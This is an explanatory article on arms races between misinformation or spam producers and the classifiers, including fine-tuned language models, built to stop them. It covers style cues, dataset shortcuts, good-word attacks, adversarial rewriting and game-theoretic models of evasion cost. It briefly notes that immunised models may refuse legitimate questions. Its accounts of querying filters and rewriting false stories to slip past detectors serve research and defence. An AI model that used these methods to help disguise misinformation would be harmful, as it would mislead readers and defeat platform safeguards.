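# Arms races between misinformation generators and models trained to resist them

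## What does a model trained to resist misinformation learn?

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not its author means to deceive; the usual word for deliberate deception is disinformation. Research on automatic defences grew quickly after the 2016 United States election, when invented stories reached large audiences on social media. Most of these defences are language models that developers train on known falsehoods. People who spread misinformation can reword it to avoid detection, much as spammers did when mail filters began to screen for wording, and text generators have made rewording easy. How long a defence keeps working therefore depends on what the model learned from its training examples. Rewording is less likely to fool a model that compares claims with the facts than one that reacts to capital letters.

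### Two kinds of defended model

A defended model is any model trained to resist misinformation. The term covers two designs, detectors and immunised models. A detector is a classifier that labels a text, for example as true or false, usually based on a score. A social network might run every shared link through a detector and send those with high scores to human fact-checkers. An immunised model is a language model, like those behind chat assistants, that has had extra training (fine-tuning) on labelled falsehoods paired with corrections. If a user asks it who directed the staged Moon landing, it should answer that nobody staged the landing, whereas a weaker model might name a director.

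*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the immunised design, which mixes fact-checked false claims into truthful training data, at 5–10% of the text. Each claim is explicitly labelled as false and paired with a correction. Training penalises the model for endorsing the claim and rewards it for correcting the claim or declining to go along with it. The model thus learns how to respond to falsehoods, whereas a detector learns to separate two sets of text. In tests on four small open models, the average share of unseen false claims rejected rose from 46% to 76%.

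The argument behind the method is about language. Raza and colleagues hold that models absorb how misinformation sounds, and they list six patterns:

- hedged assertions ("some experts believe")
- questions that presuppose a falsehood
- invented citations
- emotional amplification
- false balance between fringe and mainstream views
- causation implied by timing

No training set can contain every false claim, so the aim is for the model to learn the six patterns instead. An acknowledged drawback is that a heavily immunised model may refuse legitimate questions that merely resemble misinformation. It is also unclear how the model would handle a false claim that shows none of the six patterns, which is the kind an adversary would try to produce.

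### Four kinds of cue

A cue is any feature of a text or its context that shifts a defended model's verdict. Suppose an unknown website publishes the headline "SHOCKING: officials ADMIT tap water causes memory loss". A model could react to at least four cues in this example.

| Kind of cue | What it is | In the example | What an attacker would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | How the text makes its claim | Capitals, "shocking" | The wording |
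| Content | What the text is about | A health scare, officials | The subject, or the claim itself |
| Source | Who publishes and spreads it | A site with no track record | The outlet or the accounts |
| Evidence | How the claim compares with outside sources | No study supports it | The public record |

Style and content are hard to separate in practice. *Truth of Varying Shades* (Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, 2017) trained a word-based classifier to sort articles into trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The most heavily weighted words for hoaxes included "breaking", which is a matter of style, but also "liberals" and "trump". Those for propaganda included "vaccines" and "syria". Topic words like these work as cues only while false stories stay on the same subjects.

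A detector that reads only the text of a story has no outside evidence to check its claims against. A large language model may recognise a claim that appeared in its training data, but this helps much less with newly invented stories than with old hoaxes.

### Reading the scores

Two measures recur in this research. F1 balances missed falsehoods against false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100. It equals twice the number of falsehoods caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms, then multiplied by 100. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random false article higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 50%. For example, if three false articles score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the false article scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

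F1 depends heavily on the mix of articles. Take a detector that catches 80% of false articles and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, and run it on two collections:

| | 500 false, 500 honest | 100 false, 9,900 honest |
|---|---|---|
| False articles caught | 400 | 80 |
| False articles missed | 100 | 20 |
| Honest articles flagged | 50 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 89% | 7% |
| F1 | 84 | 14 |

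The detector is the same in both columns. Its AUROC would also be the same, because every comparison takes one article from each group. Research datasets tend to resemble the left-hand column. A platform where most content is honest is closer to the right-hand column, and a reviewer there would read about thirteen flagged articles to find one false one. A defender can catch more disguised falsehoods by flagging at a lower score, but this would also flag more honest articles.

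False alarms also fall unevenly across types of news. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four large models from early 2026 genuine articles from a single collection and counted how often each model called them fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 10.1 percentage points more often for entertainment stories than for hard news, and GPT-5.2 8.8 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. When Lai had the entertainment stories rewritten in a hard-news style, the verdicts changed little and inconsistently, so wording alone does not explain the gap. In a sample of the errors, the models tended to respond to content, treating claims about private life as inherently unverifiable and discounting entertainment reporting as a genre.

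### Why style carries any signal

The oldest rationale comes from the psychology of testimony. In 1967 the German psychologist Udo Undeutsch proposed that an account based on memory of a real experience differs in content and quality from an invented one. Forensic psychologists later built checklists on this idea, known as the Undeutsch hypothesis. The best-known checklist has 19 criteria, including the quantity of detail, and was meant for children's statements in sexual abuse cases.

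There is evidence for the hypothesis, but it is disputed. Amado, Arce and Fariña pooled 20 publications on children's statements and found that true accounts scored 0.79 standard deviations higher on the checklist than invented ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 71%. *Meta-Analyses on the Validity of Verbal Tools for Credibility Assessment* later re-analysed 71 studies, using several methods to correct for publication bias. Its estimates ranged from no effect to a large one, but on balance favoured a moderate to large effect. Courts in Germany and Sweden admit such assessments as evidence, while those in Britain and Canada do not. Without a checklist, laypeople and experts alike perform just above chance, and the verbal cues are subtle at best, according to *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*.

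Fake news researchers have borrowed the hypothesis. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, for instance, cite it as a reason to expect false and genuine news to differ in style. The inference is weak, because Undeutsch compared a witness's memories with the same witness's inventions, whereas reporters seldom write from personal memory, and a propagandist can copy an accurate agency report and change one figure. Earlier studies had also found that people refer to themselves less when they lie about their own opinions, but Rashkin and colleagues found "I" about twice as often in unreliable news as in trusted news.

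Their explanation was that trusted outlets probably edit out language that sounds too personal. That suggests the style signal has a more mundane source in the working habits of newsrooms. Reporters at established outlets quote people and give figures, and editors cut the adjectives. Sites that depend on attention have neither the staff nor the motive to do the same.

The early studies fit this account. Rashkin and colleagues compared news agency and newspaper articles with articles from seven unreliable sites. The unreliable articles used "you" 6.7 times as often and swear words seven times as often, with swearing most common in satire. They used numbers less than half as often. Hedging words, which come first on Raza and colleagues' list, were only 1.19 times as common, which suggests that hedging is a weak cue.

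*This Just In* (Horne and Adalı, 2017) compared 75 real, 75 fake and 75 satirical political stories. The fake stories had shorter bodies with fewer quotations, and longer headlines with more capitals and proper names. A simple classifier using four such features distinguished fake from real stories with 71% accuracy from the body and 78% from the headline, compared with 50% for guessing. From headlines, it distinguished fake news from satire with only 55% accuracy. Horne and Adalı concluded that fake news of the period made little effort to pass for real news and was aimed at people who read only headlines. The samples were small and date from a time when few writers of false news had to worry about detectors.

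*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) found that an article's style indicated what sort of outlet had published it, but very little about whether it was true. The study used 1,627 articles from nine publishers, and BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked each article. Style separated hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) articles from mainstream ones with an F1 of 78. Within the hyperpartisan group, the same approach told false articles from true ones with an F1 of only 46, lower than the 56 that labelling every article false would have scored.

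Potthast and colleagues still thought style could be useful for a first screening, partly because they thought it was about as hard to manipulate as to model computationally. They presumed that writers have little control over their style, which was a reasonable assumption in 2017.

### What the labels teach

Fact-checking articles one by one is slow, so many datasets rate each publisher and apply that rating to all of its articles. A model trained on these labels isn't given the reasons for them, so it learns whatever pattern predicts them most easily. If the honest articles all come from a few newsrooms, the model can learn to predict the labels from those newsrooms' habits.

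The clearest case is ISOT, a popular collection of 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. In *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on ISOT. The model reached an F1 of 99.9 on held-out ISOT articles, but 35.4 and 22.4 on two other fake-news collections, Kaggle and FakeNewsNet.

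Kishi and colleagues average the F1 scores for real and fake articles. On Kaggle, the model's 54.8% accuracy and average F1 of 35.4 are what a model would get by giving every article the same label. On FakeNewsNet, where about a quarter of the articles are fake, its accuracy was 28.5%, close to the result of calling everything fake. The model had apparently learned a rule like labeling an article fake unless it reads like a Reuters story.

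Cleaning the data does not stop a model from learning a publisher's house style. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) found the name Reuters in 99.2% of the real articles in the ISOT dataset and 0.04% of the fake ones, and a classifier could get a perfect score from the topic field alone. After Verma removed the agency's name, the topic field and thousands of duplicates, the F1 of a simple word-based classifier fell only from 99.4 to 98.1. Deleting the 1,000 most predictive words as well still left it at 92.6. The remaining signal was house style, spread across the whole vocabulary.

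That signal did not carry over to LIAR, a collection of short fact-checked political statements, where Verma's ISOT-trained models had an AUROC of 54–57%. Part of that drop must come from the change from full articles to single sentences. A test on new topics within ISOT avoids that change, and there the word-based classifier's F1 fell from 99.1 to 80.7. Most of the fall came from a different share of fake articles in the test, the effect shown in the table above. With the original share restored, F1 was 94.3. DistilBERT's greater capacity made the shortcut easier to exploit. It did slightly better than the word-based classifier on familiar topics but much worse on new ones, with an F1 of 68.9 even at the original share.

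Publisher labels can still help models generalize. Kishi and colleagues also trained on NELA-GT-2019, which draws on 261 news sources and has only publisher-level ratings. Adding it to the smaller collections raised F1 on unfamiliar datasets by 27 points on average, presumably because no single newsroom's habits predict the label across so many sources. But the score of a model trained on NELA-GT-2019 alone dropped from 78.7 to 61.3 on the following year's edition.

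Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019) go further in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack* and defend source labels outright. Such labels take little work to create and keep up to date, and performance fell only slightly on sites that were absent from training. In earlier work by Rashkin and colleagues, whose training articles came from far fewer outlets, F1 fell from 91 on familiar sources to 65 on new ones.

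The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. A model that recognises stories from a certain type of site is useful to a platform that wants to demote them. It is poorly suited to judging a false story written in the style of Reuters, or an accurate one from a small outlet with no copy editor.

### What counts as evasion

Evasion means changing a false text so that a defended model accepts it while the false claim survives. A successful evasion meets three conditions.

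1. The verdict flips. A detector passes the text, or an immunised model endorses a claim that it would otherwise have corrected.
2. The false claim survives. If the tap-water headline becomes "residents ask about water quality", the detector is right to let it through.
3. The text still serves its author's purpose. A version in the form of a forty-page technical memorandum might pass, but few people would share it.

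The third condition is easy to forget because testing persuasion requires readers, while a computer can count flipped verdicts. Horne and colleagues say that producers of unreliable news have to balance avoiding detection with keeping their message effective. Because research had found simple, negative language in widely shared content, they expected some features of misinformation to change very little.

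How hard evasion is also depends on what the attacker knows. At one extreme, the attacker has the model itself and can compute which edits would change its verdict. This is trivial with a word-based classifier like Verma's, since every word has a single weight that anyone with the file can read. Open models, including those that Raza and colleagues immunised, give this access to anyone who downloads them.

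More often the attacker can only submit texts and see the result, which may be a score or just whether a warning label appears. Each attempt uses resources, and a platform may suspend an account that makes too many. An attacker who adjusts the text to a particular defence in either of these ways is an adaptive attacker.

At the other extreme, the attacker knows nothing about the particular detector and works from a general idea of what detectors favour. Wu and colleagues tested this case on 13 detectors. They had a language model rewrite false stories in the style of a mainstream broadcaster and real ones in the style of a tabloid, and F1 fell by as much as 38 points. An attacker can easily learn what detectors favour, since researchers publish their lists of telltale features.

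## What happened when spammers adapted to filters that judged wording?

Email providers faced the same problem in the early 2000s, about twenty years before language models made rewriting easy. They began to train filters on large collections of spam and legitimate mail. The filters learned which words were typical of each, and spammers soon worked out which words to avoid and which to add. The contest is unusually well documented because archives hold millions of old spam messages and researchers can still run old filters on them.

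### How a filter adds up words

The most popular design was naive Bayes. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in honest mail, turns the ratio into a weight, and scores a new message by adding up the weights of its words. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, give the score in this form:

log [P(spam) / P(honest)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | honest)]

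The first term reflects how common spam is overall, and the sum runs over the words. If the score passes a threshold, the filter blocks the message. With logarithms to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the message is spam. Suppose that spam and honest mail are equally common, so the first term is zero, and that the filter blocks anything scoring 3 or more (odds of at least 8 to 1). A short advertisement might score as follows:

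| Word | Frequency in spam relative to honest mail | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| pills | 32 times | +5 |
| cheap | 8 times | +3 |
| order | 2 times | +1 |
| **Score of the advertisement** | | **+9** |
| meeting | 1/8 | −3 |
| attached | 1/4 | −2 |
| thanks | 1/4 | −2 |
| **Score with the three added words** | | **+2** |

The advertisement alone has odds of 512 to 1 of being spam, so the filter blocks it. Adding three office words lowers the odds to 4 to 1, and the filter lets the same offer through. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within each kind of mail, so "meeting" counts as much in favour of a message about pills as one about a budget.

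### The good-word attack

Lowd and Meek called this trick the good-word attack and measured its effect in 2005. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. Both filters add up word weights, but maximum entropy adjusts the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set each filter to wrongly block 10% of legitimate mail, then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

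A passive attacker, who gets no response from the filter, had mixed success. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already doing it. Very common English words helped, but the attacker needed between about 850 and 2,100 of them. Words that were much more frequent in ordinary text than in an archive of spam worked better. With the best list for each filter, the attacker needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. But the list that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other, and a passive attacker could not have known which to use.

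An active attacker can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with a message that the filter barely classifies as spam, then tries out words to see which ones change the classification.

| Attacker | Words needed, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, best list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
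| Active, search for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

How many test messages are worth sending depends on how many accounts the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 was reasonable for reaching 10 million inboxes, but even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in normal use, yet nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it. It gave very large weights to a few words, which improved its accuracy but also made those words more useful to an attacker who found them. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to how well it would withstand an attack.

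When Lowd and Meek padded spam with up to 100 words from the active attacker's lists, naive Bayes blocked 63% or 87% less spam, depending on the list, and maximum entropy blocked over 99% less. They then retrained both filters with 5,000 extra messages, including padded spam, which they duplicated to give it more weight. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The test favoured the filters, however, because the spammer kept using the same word lists after the filters had learned them. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

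Retraining can also harm legitimate senders. If padded spam contains enough everyday words, the filter starts to treat those words as suspicious. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which this made a filter block more legitimate mail. The experimenters proposed giving little or no weight to words that an attacker could easily guess, and relying more on words particular to each recipient's mail.

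Lowd and Meek doubted that a filter could simply look for strings of unrelated words. An attacker could copy paragraphs rich in good words from the web, or use a language model to turn the words into sentences. Using a language model was the harder option in 2005.

### A filter without good words

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) removed this weakness by training a filter in which no word could have a negative weight. "Pills" can still raise the score, but "meeting" and "thanks" get a weight of zero. In the example above, the advertisement would keep its score of 9 no matter how many office words the spammer added.

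They tested the idea on two public collections of email and gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. Seven added words were enough to get every spam message in the 2006 collection past an ordinary filter, and four were enough for the 2007 collection. No number of added words got spam past the constrained filter. The price was lower performance when nobody was attacking:

| | 2006, ordinary | 2006, constrained | 2007, ordinary | 2007, constrained |
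|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Share of spam missed | 0.7% | 18.0% | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| Share of flagged mail that was honest | 2.6% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 3.8% |

The loss makes sense because good words also carry real information. A pharmacist's email to a patient may mention pills and an order, but an ordinary filter lets it through because it also mentions an appointment and an attached form. The constrained filter can't take those words into account, so it must block the email or use a higher threshold and miss more spam.

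The protection covers only added words, so a spammer can still lower the score by removing or misspelling "pills". Fleshman and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it is worth forcing spammers to do the harder work of rewriting. That argument is weaker now that a language model can replace words about as easily as it can add them.

### Which tricks died out

Laboratory attacks show what a spammer could do. To find out what spammers actually did, Calton Pu and Steve Webb studied about three years of archived spam in 2006. They used SpamAssassin, a free filter made up of hundreds of small tests, each of which looks for one feature, such as a misspelling of "Viagra" or a forged date. They tracked how often each feature appeared from month to month and sorted the features into three groups. Their counts appear in Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, who repeated the exercise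 on a smaller collection from 2003 to 2007:

| Trend | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Fell to zero or nearly zero | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Persisted | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Mixed or highly variable | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

About half of the features died out in each study, but the other rows differ considerably. Pu and Webb had not published their sorting rules, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own. Their rule for extinction also counted features that never appeared, which may inflate their extinction figure.

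Neither count shows whether filters caused the disappearances. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, looked at this by running six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They could then compare how common a feature was before and after SpamAssassin began to test for it. Most features became rarer, though some became more common:

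| Feature | Share of spam before the test | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Sender's address ends in numbers | 19% | 6% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives no proper domain name | 3% | 9% |

The features that disappeared were mostly easy to change, such as capital letters or an incorrect date. Of the ten persistent features that Guerra and colleagues list, five concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the receiving one. Many spammers were sending through other people's infected home computers, and could not easily make these look like a company's mail server. This fits the assumption in formal models of the contest that an adversary first drops the cues that are easiest to change. Capitals in headlines, which Horne and Adalı found to be more common in fake news, would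 be among the easiest.

SpamAssassin's tests do not always explain why a trick declined. Tricks that hid words in a message's formatting code began to decline at the end of 2003, but SpamAssassin did not test for them until 2004. Other filters may have caught them earlier, or spammers may have dropped them for other reasons.

Even so, the rules soon became less effective. The version released in January 2007 was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Its developers had written the rules for spam they had already seen. Yet in 2010 the 2007 version was still the best match for more than 15% of messages, either because some senders used outdated software or because they had returned to tricks that newer versions no longer caught well. Guerra and colleagues therefore suggest running old and new filters together. Wang, Irani and Pu,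 in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, extended the record to 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013, and still described spam as a persistent, changing problem.

### Attacks on neural filters

Newer filters use neural networks, which take account of word order and context, so a few stray good words ought to matter less. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can attacked six of these filters in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025). Five were small networks they trained from scratch, and the sixth was DistilBERT, a compact language model from 2019. Before any attack, all six were 97–99% accurate on a collection that combines spam with the mail of employees at the energy company Enron.

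The attacker could ask one of the filters how spam-like each word was, and then altered the words that mattered most. The effect depended heavily on the kind of change:

| Change | Accuracy of the six filters |
|---|---|
| None | 97–99% |
| Replace chosen words with synonyms | 94–97% |
| Insert random letters into chosen words | 64–85% |
| Replace chosen words with an unknown symbol | 55–89% |

The changes that hurt the filters most also damaged the message. Inserting letters turned "localhost" into "loscahblhost", and a reader who sees a blank symbol in place of the product's name cannot tell what is being sold. Such edits fail the requirement that a text still serve its author's purpose. Replacing words with synonyms kept the message readable but hardly affected the filters, partly because the program's dictionary had no synonyms for many of the chosen words, so it changed few of them.

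The attack most similar to the good-word attack inserted an innocent sentence into each spam message. Five of the six filters stayed at 91–98% accuracy. The reported accuracy of the sixth is 59%, although Hotoğlu and colleagues describe all six as resilient to this attack.

They also had GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, write 500 spam and 500 honest emails. The five small networks classified only 32–46% of them correctly, worse than guessing, and DistilBERT managed 71%. This is weak evidence that spammers can use language models to evade filters, because nobody had adjusted the emails to get past one. Both the spam and the honest emails also differed from the Enron mail used to train the filters, much as Kaggle's articles differed from the Reuters stories in ISOT. The low accuracy may be due more to the narrow training data than to the generator's skill.

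### What providers added beyond wording

Large email providers also use several kinds of evidence that rewording a message doesn't change. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite figures that Gmail and Yahoo block 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but these figures describe entire systems rather than wording filters alone.

Filters can also use the sender's reputation. If an internet address has sent a lot of spam, a provider can refuse its mail without reading it. Spammers responded by spreading their mailings over many infected computers. In *Behavioral Characteristics of Spammers and Their Network Reachability Properties*, Duan, Gopalan and Yuan studied two months of mail at a large American university, 25 million messages in all. Of the servers that sent nothing but spam, 93% sent only a small number of messages each, too few to establish much of a record. Only 58% of the networks that sent nothing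 but spam sent so few, so judging a whole network by its reputation catches more spam, but risks blocking legitimate senders on the same network.

Reputation is of little use if spammers can forge the sender's name. Three standards address this:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM attaches a cryptographic signature, which shows that the domain vouches for the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts on the way.
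- DMARC checks that the verified domain matches the one the recipient sees, and lets its owner ask other providers to reject mail that fails.

Authentication does not show that a sender is honest. A spammer can register a new domain and authenticate it correctly, but the domain starts without a good reputation, and once people complain, it loses any it has gained.

Recipients can mark a message as spam with one click, and these complaints give providers a constant supply of new labels for retraining. Since 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use all three standards and keep their complaint rate below 0.3%.

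These measures don't have to stop every message, because spam earns very little per message. In 2008 a team led by the computer scientist Chris Kanich took control of part of a network of infected computers and redirected the links in its spam to a copy of an online pharmacy. Nearly 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases, worth less than $3,000 in total. At that rate, even a small rise in costs matters. In 2006, for example, spammers got past word filters by sending pictures of their text. The pictures used more bandwidth, so spammers could send fewer messages, and according to the Taipei Times (2006), filter developers soon caught up.

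Spammers also relied on banks to collect their customers' money. In 2011 a team led by Kirill Levchenko bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. A handful of banks processed payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software in the study. Pressure on those banks could hurt spammers however well they worded their messages.

### How far the comparison with misinformation holds

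Spam has to give its recipient something to act on, such as a link, a phone number or the name of a stock, and a provider can block a known link whatever the wording around it. A false claim, such as that tap water causes memory loss, is complete without any of these. A defender could try to recognise the claim itself, but it can take countless forms, whereas a link can't be altered freely because it has to work when the reader clicks it.

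Sender reputation and authentication are also much less effective against misinformation. A spammer has to deliver millions of copies, which leaves a trail, but a false story can start with a single post and spread through people who believe it. Their accounts are genuine and often have long, blameless histories.

Labels for misinformation are also less reliable than labels for spam. Recipients are the best judges of whether they wanted an email, but Lowd and Meek still found labelling errors and disagreement about what counted as spam. Readers of a false story often don't know that it is false, and they may report a true one because they dislike it. Fact-checkers are more reliable but much slower. Retraining made the filters effective again in Lowd and Meek's tests because labelled examples of the new spam were available, but labelled examples of new misinformation may take time to obtain.

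Mail filters also have less trouble with false alarms, because spam is so common. Irwin and Friedman cite estimates that it made up as much as 80% of attempted email. At that rate, 97% of the earlier example detector's flags would be correct, compared with 7% when only 1% of articles were false. A mail filter can therefore use cues that would be too crude where falsehoods are rare.

The comparison with spam works best for sites that publish invented stories to earn advertising money. Like spammers, they need many clicks, and advertising networks can cut off their income much as banks can cut off a spammer's. The comparison works less well for a political operation, which doesn't need to sell anything and may be funded by a government.

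Spammers had an easier task than writers of false news in one respect, because they could put their good words below the advertisement, or in white text on a white background, where few recipients would notice them. Readers see a whole news story, and a paragraph of unrelated words would give a false one away, so its writer has to change the wording of the story itself.

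## When is a cue too costly for an adversary to remove?

Spammers stopped using capital letters in subject lines, which cost nothing, but kept sending from infected computers because the alternative was paying for proper servers. Since 2004, computer scientists have built mathematical models of this choice, in which removing each cue has a cost and an adversary removes cues only if getting past the detector is worth more than the total cost.

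### The basic game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, set out the game on which much of the later work builds. The players are a spammer and a naive Bayes filter. For each message that the filter would block, the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes those changes only if

C(x, x′) < G

Here x is the original message and x′ the disguised one. C is the summed cost of the individual changes, and G is how much more the spammer gains when the message gets through than when it is caught. The cost includes lost effectiveness, which keeps a spammer from editing an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything.

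The filter's designer can do the same calculation and prepare for the result. Once spammers disguise their messages, old spam no longer shows how often new spam takes the form x′. The designer replaces that frequency with

P(x′ | disguised spam) = Σ P(x | original spam)

where the sum runs over every original message that a spammer would send as x′. A message that barely passes the ordinary filter, and contains several words typical of honest mail, now becomes suspicious because a disguised advertisement would look like that.

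Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could change up to 20 words in each spam message.

| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Add words | 481 | 93 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Neither filter wrongly blocked more than two legitimate messages. But the test favored the anticipating filter, because it had the spammer's exact costs and method built in and the spammer wrongly assumed it was an ordinary filter.

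When the spammer and the filter both kept adapting, they fell into a cycle. The spammer added innocent words, and the retrained filter began to treat them as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, and once they had disappeared from spam, the filter treated them as innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. Standard methods for handling concept drift (change over time in the data a model receives) don't solve this problem, because they treat the change as independent of the model.

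### A false article with three cues

The same reasoning applies to a false news article. Suppose a detector gives every article a starting score of −1.8, adds points for each of three cues it finds, and flags any article whose total is above 0. The attacker gains 1 if the article is not flagged.

| Cue | Points | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensational wording | +2.0 | 0.1 |
| Missing sources | +1.5 | 0.3 |
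| Contradiction by evidence | +3.0 | 5 |

A false article with all three cues scores 4.7. Toning down the wording and adding some invented references costs the attacker 0.4, but the article still scores 1.2 and the detector flags it. The lowest-cost version that passes has neither the contradiction nor the sensational wording. It scores −0.3 and costs 5.1, which exceeds the attacker's gain of 1.

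Without the evidence cue, the same article scores 1.7. Toning down the wording is then enough to lower the score to −0.3, at a cost of 0.1.

A designer might respond by raising the weight on sensational wording from 2.0 to 4.0. The original article would now score 3.7 without the evidence cue, but the toned-down version would still score −0.3, because removing a cue removes all its points, whatever its weight. Toning the article down would also still cost the attacker 0.1.

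The higher weight also wrongly flags more honest writers. A well-sourced, accurate article in fully sensational language already scores 0.2 under the original weights, which is a false alarm. A similar article that is half as sensational gets half the points for sensational language, so it scores −0.8 under the original weights and passes. With the higher weight, it also scores 0.2 and is flagged.

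Raising the other style weight helps only a little. If missing sources added 2.0 points, the attacker would have to remove both style cues, at a total cost of 0.4. No choice of weights can raise the cost further, because an article with neither cue scores −1.8, the same as a sober, well-sourced honest article. Catching it would require flagging everything, which *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019) rules out by requiring the classifier to accept a minimum share of honest items.

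A cue that is hard to remove also has to be strong enough to trigger a flag by itself. If contradiction added only 1.5 points, removing the two style cues would lower the article's score to −0.3 for just 0.4, and the detector would pass it despite the contradiction. Ordinary training could produce such a detector, because if style already separates true from false articles in the training data, the evidence cue adds little and may receive a low weight.

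The result also depends on how much the attacker gains from getting through. An attacker who gains 10, perhaps a government trying to influence an election, would accept the loss of 5.1.

### Searching for the cheapest disguise

The attacker in this example knows every weight. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many test messages an attacker without that knowledge would need to find the disguise that changes the message least. Their attacker starts with one message the filter blocks and one it accepts, and learns only whether each test message gets through.

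If the cues are matters of degree, such as the number of exclamation marks, and the filter uses their weighted sum, an attacker can find the heavily weighted cues fairly easily. The attacker gradually changes a blocked message toward an accepted one until the verdict flips. The message is now close to the threshold, and the attacker varies one cue at a time. If a small change flips the verdict, that cue has a large weight.

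The least costly disguise then changes only the cue with the highest ratio of weight to cost. In the example above, the ratio is 20 for sensational wording, 5 for missing sources and 0.6 for contradiction. If the defender doubles the weight on sensational wording, its ratio rises to 40, which makes it a better target for the adversary.

Cues that are either present or absent, such as individual words, are harder to search. Even finding out whether a word can ever change the filter's verdict may take an impractical amount of computation. Lowd and Meek nevertheless devised a method that gets spam past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided every change counts equally. It starts from a message the filter accepts and brings it closer to the original spam by undoing changes or replacing two of them with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result.

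They ran it against the two kinds of filter from their good-word experiments, again trained on Hotmail messages:

| Words available to the attacker | Filter | Median words changed | Median test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |

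More than half of the disguises cost at most 17% more than the true minimum. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the verdict, which made up 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

A platform would probably notice an account that posted 10,000 versions of a story, but an attacker can run that many tests on an open model in private.

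### Committing to a detector first

A defender usually has to deploy a detector before attackers respond to it. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) therefore treats the defender as a leader and the email sender as a follower who sees the filter and reacts. The leader should choose the filter that will work best after the reaction, even if another works better on existing mail.

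They prefer this to two older approaches. One assumes that the sender wants to do the defender as much harm as possible, which is too pessimistic because most fraudsters want a profit. The other assumes that both sides move at once, which is wrong if the sender can test the filter.

Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 messages from the oldest part of each of four email collections and tested them on later mail. On three collections, their two best leader-follower filters did better than ordinary ones. On the fourth, which covered only about three months, most methods performed similarly. The advantage also shrank as training data grew. Nobody had written the later spam to defeat these filters, so the results are better evidence of how the filters handle ordinary change over time than of how they handle an adaptive attacker.

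*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applied the leader-follower idea to people who want a favourable decision, such as a place at a school. Its example is the number of books in a student's home, which predicts success at school. If a school selected students on this basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

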